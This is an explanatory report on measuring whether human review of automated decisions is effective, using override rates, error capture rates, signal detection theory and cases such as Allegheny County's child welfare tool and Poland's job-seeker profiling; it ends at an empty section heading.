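# Measuring whether human oversight of automated decisions is meaningful

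## What does it mean to measure human oversight?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks what an algorithm has recommended or decided about someone and has the power to change it. Public agencies and companies use it for welfare claims, bail, hiring, credit and the removal of social media posts, and the law often requires them to. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found 41 policy documents, including statutes, agency manuals and court rulings, that prescribe or discuss some form of human oversight for the public sector.

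Measuring human oversight means finding out whether it improves decisions, by counting how many of the algorithm's mistakes the reviewer catches and how many of its correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly changes. Neither number is easy to get, and much of what organisations record about their reviewers is only indirect evidence of either.

### Review before and after the decision takes effect

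In a reviewed decision, an algorithm uses the data on a case to produce a recommendation, which may be a score, a classification, a ranking or a proposed decision. A reviewer then accepts or changes the recommendation. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

At Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), staff review some requests for benefit advances before a decision is made. People who cannot wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of the system, a machine learning classifier assesses the risk of these requests before any money is paid. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. The staff member does not see the score. DWP's *UC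 Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) explains that the department mixes high-risk referrals with cases from a control group and does not tell staff that the model made the referral. By contrast, a judge who receives a risk score on a defendant knows the algorithm's assessment from the start.

Complaints about content moderation are an example of human review after an automated decision. A platform's software can take down a post at once, and the user can then complain. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the platform to reverse unwarranted decisions and to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, which may not rest solely on automated means. An analysis on the law site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise at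 a higher level rather than read every complaint.

The timing of a review matters to the person affected. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, treats the period before an output takes effect as critical because a reviewer can still prevent the harm. Review on request comes too late for that and, as Green points out, depends on people who may not know they can ask for it. Timing also matters to the evaluator, because if reviewers see only contested decisions, or only a sample, errors in all the other cases go uncounted.

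### Four possible results

Suppose the decision is yes or no. The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible results.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Error corrected | Error goes through |
| **Recommendation is right** | New error introduced | Correct decision stands |

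Overriding a wrong recommendation guarantees the right answer only when there are two possible answers. Poland's employment service, one of the cases in the EDPS briefing, used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, so an adviser who rejected a wrong category could still have picked another wrong one.

Four rates follow from the table:

- The algorithm error rate, *p*, is the share of all recommendations that are wrong.
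- The error capture rate, *h*, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that reviewers override.
- The override rate is the number of overrides, good and bad together, divided by all the recommendations reviewed.

In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from its background, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate.

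This report uses an invented benefits office to compare measures on the same numbers. The office's algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations, each to pay or refuse a claim, and a reviewer sees every one before the decision takes effect. 500 recommendations are wrong and 9,500 are right, so *p* is 5%. The office would calculate *h* over the 500 wrong recommendations and *f* over the 9,500 right ones. One percentage point of *h* equals 5 decisions and one percentage point of *f* equals 95, so a false override rate that looks negligible can outweigh many corrected errors.

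These rates weight all errors equally. Refusing money to someone who needs it for rent counts as one wrong recommendation, and so does paying someone who is slightly over the income limit. An office that cares about the difference, as it presumably should, has to calculate *h* and *f* separately for refusals and payments.

### Where does the right answer come from?

The figure of 500 is assumed, and a real office has no such figure. Its files contain the recommendation and the final decision, but the office needs a reference answer to know whether either was right.

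The rules sometimes supply a correct answer, as when a claimant's income is plainly above a fixed limit, but often they do not. The EDPS briefing contrasts checking that a picture shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether the driver is committing an offence. For some tasks, such as deciding whether language is toxic, the answer varies with the community affected. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) raises the same difficulty about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A reviewer who corrects an output that is unfair under one definition may make it unfair under another.

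Evaluators mostly rely on later outcomes, on fresh judgment by experts or on planted errors.

Evaluators can check decisions against later outcomes, but they have to wait for those outcomes. COMPAS, a risk tool in American criminal courts, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, so an evaluator can compare the prediction with the arrest record two years on. Two problems are more serious than the delay. An arrest is an imperfect measure of whether someone committed a crime, and the decision itself affects the outcome. A judge who detains a defendant removes most of the opportunity for a new arrest, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Similarly, when a claimant is refused an advance, there is no payment to show whether the claimant would have been honest.

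Experts can instead decide a sample of cases afresh. They should do so without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision, because knowing an earlier judgment can bias a later one, as the EDPS briefing notes when it describes two people assessing a case in parallel. Expert time is expensive, and when experts disagree, someone has to choose whose answer counts. A random sample of 200 cases from the benefits office would also contain only about 10 wrong recommendations, so each one would move the estimate of *h* by ten percentage points.

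Planting errors avoids the problem of the unknown answer, because the evaluator knows what is wrong with each case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 people who each used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks that participants could run but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable outcome, an *h* of 39%.

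It is harder to say how well such a figure applies to ordinary work. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a much higher or lower overall figure. Taking the test may also change how people behave. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of that rise, but people probably also look harder after learning that they missed something.

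### Conditions, conduct and results

Because reference answers are so expensive to produce, organisations tend to collect other evidence about their reviewers. Some of it is about working conditions, meaning whether reviewers have the authority to override decisions, enough time and adequate training. Some is about conduct, such as which documents reviewers open and how often they override. Evidence of results is about which errors occurred and whether anyone corrected them.

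The fullest account of the conditions comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they ask what must be true of a person who can reliably do that. Their answer is that the person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
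- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that there is a risk and what would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

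On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight means moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. These are all matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

The scheme helps diagnose failures. Poland's advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but the EDPS briefing reports heavy workloads, little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. The advisers therefore had less causal power than their formal authority implied. Under Robodebt, Australia matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for checking. Management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. These employees lacked fitting intentions, and their employer was the cause.

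The four conditions are harder to use as a basis for measurement than they look. An auditor can confirm that a training course took place, but Sterz and colleagues require that the reviewer know enough, and the most direct way to establish that is to see whether the reviewer recognises errors. Epistemic access in this strict sense is close to being a result. A looser reading makes it a checklist item, and Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that an organisation can pass a checklist without its oversight being effective. The report of an expert seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, sensibly distinguishes oversight itself from the training, design and organisation that make it possible.

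Observing what reviewers do brings an evaluator closer to measuring whether oversight works, but it is not enough. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). The three did not always match. Participants missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they handed over the work with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it. An activity log would have recorded them reviewing code even though they missed the defects.

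*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed framework for judging oversight by its results. It defines oversight as deliberate human monitoring of an AI system and intervention to reduce risk, and it judges effectiveness by how much oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework separates a task layer, where the work is done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In its hospital example, a radiologist reads brain scans using an AI tool, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's accuracy.

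Oversight in this framework also happens on several timescales. Real-time oversight corrects a single output, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to retraining the model, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The rates *h* and *f* describe real-time oversight. An office could have a poor *h* and still reduce harm over a year if its reviewers reported the few errors they caught and the developers fixed the cause.

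Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three standards of success, from least to most demanding. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails. Error detection means that people identify bad outputs and override them, which is roughly what *h* measures. Synergy means that people also leave good outputs alone, so that human and machine together do better than either would alone. Showing synergy requires a high *h*, a low *f*, and a comparison with the algorithm and the person each working alone.

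### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green objects that policymakers have written oversight into law without checking whether people can do it. Of the 41 documents in the survey, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches require an ability that most studies have not found in people. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and they follow bad advice and discount good advice. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. The usual remedies have also worked poorly. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and over-reliance persists after training.

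If Green is right, an oversight requirement can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and by shifting blame for its failures from the officials who bought the system to the frontline reviewer. The shift in blame would remain even if reviewers were good at catching errors, so no value of *h* can rule it out.

Green cites a study of the child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues read the wider literature as mixed. It seems safest to assume that the ability to correct an algorithm's errors varies with the task, the people and the working conditions, and that an agency has to demonstrate it for its own case. Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it uses the algorithm.

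### Automation bias and deference

Much of the pessimism about reviewers concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Sterz and colleagues adopt a well-known description of it, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The bias becomes more likely as the system gets more reliable, because checking a system that is nearly always right seems a poor use of time.

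Deference is narrower than automation bias, which is a tendency that shows over many cases. A reviewer defers in a particular case by accepting a recommendation because the algorithm made it, without their own judgment of the case to support it. Deferring need not lead to a mistake. The distinction between deferring and agreeing can still matter legally because, according to the EDPS briefing, a decision that a person approves without real review is in effect an automated one.

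Ordinary records do not show whether a reviewer examined a case or simply accepted the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose a benefits office's algorithm correctly recommends paying a claim. One reviewer reads the file, works out the claimant's income and agrees. Another presses "accept" without opening the file. Both leave the same record, a recommendation to pay and a decision to pay. Checking their decisions against a reference answer does not help, because both are right. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers could have reached that figure by examining every case and usually finding the algorithm correct, or by examining very little. To distinguish between these possibilities, an evaluator needs evidence beyond the final decision, such as the officer's own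 assessment from before the recommendation appeared.

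## What does an override rate show?

The Spanish police officers who followed VioGén in 95% of cases had an override rate of 5%. An organisation can easily calculate this rate from records it already keeps, without knowing the correct decision in each case, but the rate does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

### One equation, two unknowns

Suppose an algorithm makes *N* recommendations. A share *p* of them is wrong, and reviewers override a share *h* of the wrong ones, which gives *p* × *h* × *N* overrides. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is right, and reviewers override a share *f* of those, which gives another (1 − *p*) × *f* × *N*. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the override rate, *r*:

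*r* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Even an office that knows both *r* and *p* has one equation with two unknowns, *h* and *f*. At the benefits office *p* is 5%. If *r* is 4%, *h* could be anything from 0 (with *f* at about 4.2%) to 80% (with *f* at 0).

Suppose two groups of reviewers each override 400 of the office's 10,000 recommendations. Group A reads the files, while Group B picks its 400 cases at random.

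| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 500) | 300 | 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 9,500) | 100 | 380 |
| Error capture rate, *h* | 60% | 4% |
| False override rate, *f* | 1.05% | 4% |
| Override rate, *r* | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 300 | 860 |

Group B overrides at random, so it rejects the same share of right and wrong recommendations, and its *h* and *f* both equal its override rate. Without review, the office would have made 500 wrong decisions. Group A reduces that number and Group B greatly increases it, but a manager who looked only at the override rate would think the groups were equally active.

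An evaluator could tell the groups apart by asking experts to check a sample of the overrides. The experts would find about 75% of Group A's overrides justified and about 5% of Group B's. This check takes much less work than re-deciding 10,000 cases, but it does not measure how many errors the reviewers missed. A reviewer who made only ten overrides, all of them justified, would get a perfect score and might still have missed hundreds of errors. To estimate how many errors were missed, the experts would also need to check a sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted.

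### What the rate can prove

The equation does limit *h*. Since *f* cannot be negative, *p* × *h* cannot be larger than *r*, so *h* is at most *r*/*p*. If the benefits office had an override rate of 0.6%, its reviewers would have made 60 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, they would have caught 60 of the 500 wrong recommendations, or 12%.

An evaluator can use this limit knowing only a minimum error rate. For example, if they are confident that at least 3% of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers overrode 0.6%, they can conclude that the reviewers caught at most a fifth of the errors. The limit assumes that both rates cover the same cases.

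A high override rate can also prove that reviewers changed correct recommendations. If the office's reviewers overrode 20% of recommendations, they would have changed 2,000, and since only 500 were wrong, at least 1,500 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In general, *f* is at least (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), here about 16%. The equation is least informative when the override rate is close to the error rate, as it is for Groups A and B, because nearly perfect reviewers and useless ones can both produce that rate.

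### Low rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Poland used an algorithm that scored each job seeker on 24 items and assigned them a category, or profile, that determined the help they could apply for. Staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, according to *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022).

To turn this figure into a limit on *h*, an evaluator would need to know how many profiles were wrong, and it is hard to say what would count as a wrong profile. The law required help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the scoring so that about 60% of people would land in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, and it did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, staff corrected fewer than 40% of the errors, but if only 3% were wrong, they could have corrected every one.

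Many staff were critical of the tool, so the low override rate was not a sign that they approved of it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a chapter in a civil society report, cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found staff critical of the tool but reluctant to override it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

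Staff could also disagree with the algorithm without overriding it. They entered most of the answers that the software scored, and some used those entries to influence the result. An adviser who thought a person belonged in the second profile could choose answers that produced it, and the software would then record a recommendation and a final decision that matched. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe such workarounds as invisible, so nobody can add them to the 4%. The figure shows that staff rarely used the formal override, but how often they disagreed with the algorithm, or let it decide for them, remains unknown.

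The audit figure for VioGén, a 5% override rate, also comes without the tool's error rate. If the tool misjudged 20% of cases, officers corrected at most a quarter of its errors. The EDPS briefing, which recommends that external auditors examine how far reviewers depend on a system, is sensibly cautious about the Spanish figure. It is less cautious about HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess the risk that a suspect would reoffend. The briefing calls officers' frequent agreement with HART a classic case of automation bias, although they could equally have agreed with it because it was accurate.

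### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Knowing *h* and *f* separately would settle much of this, but finding them requires a reference answer. A software fault in Allegheny County provided a rough one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how child welfare staff responded to erroneous scores.

Workers on the county's hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call about possible abuse or neglect, meaning to have it investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records on the family's past contact with public services. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", but workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

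During the period studied, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some calls' scores were too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some calls had received the mandatory label by mistake and others had wrongly gone without it.

Workers screened in 66% of all calls with the label and 57% of calls labeled by mistake, so they overrode the label 34% of the time overall and 43% of the time when it was wrong. They must have overridden correct labels less than 34% of the time, because the overall rate is an average of the rates for correct and wrong labels.

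The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw. When the score was too high, workers adjusted noticeably only in the top band.

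These conditional rates are more informative than the overall 34% because they compare what workers did when the tool was wrong with what they did when it was right. Workers who followed the tool blindly, or who overrode it at random like Group B, would have treated both kinds of call alike. Random overriding could still have produced an overall rate of 34%. (Signal detection theory turns *h* and *f* into separate measures of how well reviewers tell errors apart, *d′*, and how readily they override, *c*.)

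The 43% only approximates an error capture rate, because the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have produced with the correct inputs. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a child's risk. The county also did not expect workers to follow the score every time, because they had to weigh what the caller said and whether there had been a recent investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some evidence that workers were right to depart from the score. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that workers screened out.

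Some recalculated scores also differed from the originals because information about the family had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. Those scores may reflect facts the worker could not have known. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

The results also don't show that workers noticed a fault. Many may instead have formed their own view of the family, since they could look up the correct records in the county's database and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined later and had never worked without a score would do as well.

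Reviewers do not always respond to the quality of a recommendation. The EDPS briefing describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The researchers found no tendency among the professionals to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones.

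### What counts as an override

Two organisations with identical reviewers can report different override rates because they count cases differently, so the denominator is the first thing to check. Suppose the benefits office also pays 30,000 simple claims automatically, with no reviewer. If it includes them in the total, Group A's 400 overrides give a rate of 1% instead of 4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families with an open investigation, because workers had no choice to make about either. They also had to count calls and children separately, since one call can concern several children. Their data contained 11,802 calls but 27,575 records of individual children.

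Partial changes need a rule too. If the algorithm recommends paying £400 a month and the reviewer pays £390, the final decision differs from the recommendation, so it counts as an override, just as refusing the claim altogether would. An office that recorded only switches between paying and refusing would count it as agreement. It is probably clearest to count every change and report the size of the changes alongside the rate.

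An override rate based on final decisions can miss disagreements that were escalated. In Allegheny County, a supervisor could refuse a hotline worker's request to screen out a call with the mandatory label. The final decision would then match the label, and the worker's objection would not be counted. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers spot errors should record what they proposed as well as what happened. It should also separately report cases still waiting for a supervisor, because counting them as acceptances lowers the rate and leaving them out removes some of the hardest cases.

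Paperwork affects the override rate by changing what reviewers do. Polish advisers had to justify their choice of profile only if it differed from the algorithm's, so an adviser with doubts and a long queue had a reason to accept the algorithm's choice. According to the EDPS briefing, the managers who discouraged overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Requiring reasons only for overrides also lets auditors see why staff rejected some recommendations but not why they accepted others. Asking for a short reason in every case would make accepting as much work as overriding, though busy reviewers might soon paste in a stock phrase. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would take less work.

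Such pressures make it risky to compare override rates between organisations. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped how frontline staff oversaw the algorithm. A difference in rates between two offices may reflect their forms and managers more than the skill of their staff.

### Direction, reviewers and trends

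An override that grants someone money has very different consequences from one that takes it away, so an office should report the two separately. Separate figures can also reveal errors that the overall rate hides. Suppose the benefits office's algorithm recommends 8,000 payments, of which 200 are wrong, and 2,000 refusals, of which 300 are wrong. Reviewers override 400 recommendations, turning 380 payments into refusals and 20 refusals into payments. Based on the overall rate of 4% alone, *h* could be as high as 80%. The separate figures show that reviewers corrected at most 20 of the 300 wrong refusals, under 7%, and refused at least 180 people whom the algorithm had rightly recommended paying.

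Research on American courts suggests that the direction of overrides matters in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced some incorrect recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones. Their review also cites Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A single override rate for each court would not have shown either pattern.

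Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. An average can conceal even larger differences between individuals. Suppose ten reviewers at the benefits office each receive 1,000 cases at random. Nine accept every recommendation and the tenth overrides 400. The office's override rate is still 4%, but the tenth reviewer saw only about 50 wrong recommendations. The office therefore caught at most about 10% of its errors, and around 350 of the overrides were mistakes. Smaller differences between reviewers may be due to chance. A reviewer with a 4% chance of overriding each of 200 cases will make eight overrides on average, but anywhere from three to thirteen would be unsurprising.

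Changes over time are just as easy to misread, because the rate depends on the algorithm as well as the reviewers. If an update cut the algorithm's error rate from 5% to 2%, Group A's override rate would fall from 4% to about 2.2% with no change in *h* or *f*. A manager might conclude that the reviewers had become complacent. Missing a real decline is more dangerous. If the algorithm's error rate doubled to 10% while Group A's *h* fell from 60% to 30%, the override rate would stay at about 4%, but the number of errors going through would rise from 200 to 700. Setting a minimum override rate to prevent complacency would not catch this decline, and reviewers could meet the minimum by doing what Group B does.

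## Can reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones?

Groups A and B at the benefits office overrode the same number of recommendations, but Group A was far better at choosing which ones to override. Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones from how much evidence of error they need before they override. The override rate combines the two. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) lists military radar, medical diagnosis, policing and child welfare among its uses.

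### Sensitivity and criterion

In oversight, a wrong recommendation is the signal and an override is the response. Each case gives the reviewer some evidence of error, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income on the claim form. Wrong recommendations tend to come with more of this evidence than right ones, but some right recommendations look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine.

The simplest version of the theory puts the evidence on a single scale and assumes that it forms two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. The reviewer has a cutoff on the scale and overrides whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but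 an evaluator can calculate both numbers from the error capture rate and the false override rate:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]/2

The function *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 60% | 4% |
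| *f* | 1.05% | 4% |
| *z*(*h*) | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| *z*(*f*) | −2.31 | −1.75 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.56 | 0 |
| Criterion, *c* | 1.03 | 1.75 |

A *d′* of 0 means reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, as Group B does. A *c* of 0 means the share of wrong recommendations they accept equals the share of right ones they override. Positive values of *c* mean they lean towards accepting recommendations, and negative values mean they lean towards overriding them. Group B's reviewers pick cases at random rather than weighing evidence, so their *c* of 1.75 is just their 4% override rate in another form.

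People's criterion can shift without a visible change in their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and their criterion, *c*, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone.

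A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme, so the results show how advice changes people's judgment of the task, not how well they catch bad advice. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same criterion. The participants were members of the public who each judged 20 puzzles, which is weak evidence for a claim about professionals.

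### How much evidence justifies an override?

Group A's positive *c* may look like excessive caution, but when errors are rare, a reviewer should need a lot of evidence before overriding. How much depends on the algorithm error rate and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. The standard way to express the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears with wrong recommendations than with right ones. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should override when

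likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false override / cost of a missed error]

At the benefits office *p* is 5%, so if both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for overriding is a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suppose a mismatched payslip turns up in 38% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones, which is a ratio of exactly 19. That is 190 of the 500 wrong recommendations and 190 of the 9,500 right ones, so a reviewer who overrides whenever they see a mismatch will be right only half the time.

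With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is *e* raised to the power *d′* × *c*. The best *c* is therefore the natural logarithm of the threshold divided by *d′*. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, anyone who knows the signal's probability, the costs and benefits, and the sensitivity can calculate the best criterion. For the benefits office with equal costs, the results are:

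| *d′* | Best *c* | *h* | *f* | Overrides in 10,000 | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 6 | 499 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 223 | 405 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 70% | 0.7% | 411 | 213 |

A reviewer with a *d′* of 1 has some ability to spot errors but should override only about six times in 10,000 cases, because more overrides would do more harm than good. An auditor who saw that rate and suspected rubber-stamping would still have a point, since the review prevents only one wrong decision in 10,000 and is hardly worth paying for.

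Group A's criterion was close to ideal. The best *c* for its *d′* of 2.56 is 1.15, and the group's was 1.03. Using the best *c* would have left about 296 wrong decisions instead of 300.

Changing how the two mistakes are weighted makes a much bigger difference. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a false override, the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9. Reviewers as sensitive as Group A should then override about 10% of recommendations, catching 85% of the errors and wrongly changing about 600 right recommendations. An office can't judge whether its reviewers are too cautious until it has decided how bad each mistake is. It may need different thresholds for payments and refusals.

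Disagreeing with a recommendation can also burden the reviewer. Polish job centre advisers who disagreed with the algorithm had to write a justification and sometimes answer to a disapproving manager. These burdens have nothing to do with the job seeker, but they give an adviser reason to demand more evidence than the formula recommends before disagreeing.

### What happens when errors are rare?

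People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this effect on radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. They added them slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added mammogram. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

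The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

With those rates, the formulas give a *c* of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which is the expected shift. But *d′* is also higher in the laboratory, at about 1.8 compared with 1.4. These figures are rough because they pool different readers. The settings also differed in more than rarity, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been stronger in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but a test session may still have made people more attentive.

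Evidence from other search tasks suggests that having few targets mainly affects the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with few targets to one where about half the cases had a target. With few targets, people's criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The true average shift is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

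Part of this shift may be a rational response to rarity. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. The rates *h* and *f* alone can't settle which explanation is right. If Group A's reviewers accepted half of their cases without reading them, *h* would fall to 30% and *f* to about 0.5%. The formulas would then give a *d′* of 2.0 and a *c* of 1.5, and an evaluator could mistake this inattention for a mixture of weaker skill and greater caution.

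These results may not fully apply to reviewers who read files instead of searching images. In the search experiments, feedback after each case made the shift larger, probably by reminding people how rare the targets were. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, the effect reverses without feedback, and people apply the rare category more freely. Caruso and colleagues also cite a face-matching experiment in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Benefits reviewers seldom learn whether a decision was right, so the rarity of errors may affect them less than the search experiments suggest.

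The effect still matters when testing reviewers, because a test with many errors can make them seem to catch a larger share of errors than they do in ordinary work. Suppose an office tests people as sensitive as Group A on recommendations of which half are wrong, and they adjust to the best criterion for equal costs. They would catch 90% of the errors and wrongly override 10% of the right recommendations. In ordinary work, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, they would catch only 55% of the errors at the best criterion. If the office reported the 90%, it would greatly exaggerate its protection against errors, even though its reviewers had the same *d′* in both settings. It would do better to report *d′* from the test and estimate *c* from ordinary work.

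Adding even a few errors can change the behaviour that an evaluator wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students got better at finding these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and feedback to a block of 250. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, and that it depended on the added targets resembling the real ones.

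How often each kind of error occurs may matter as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 types of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who reliably catches common income errors could miss an error involving an unusual immigration rule, and an average *h* would not show this.

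### Base rates and one-sided advice

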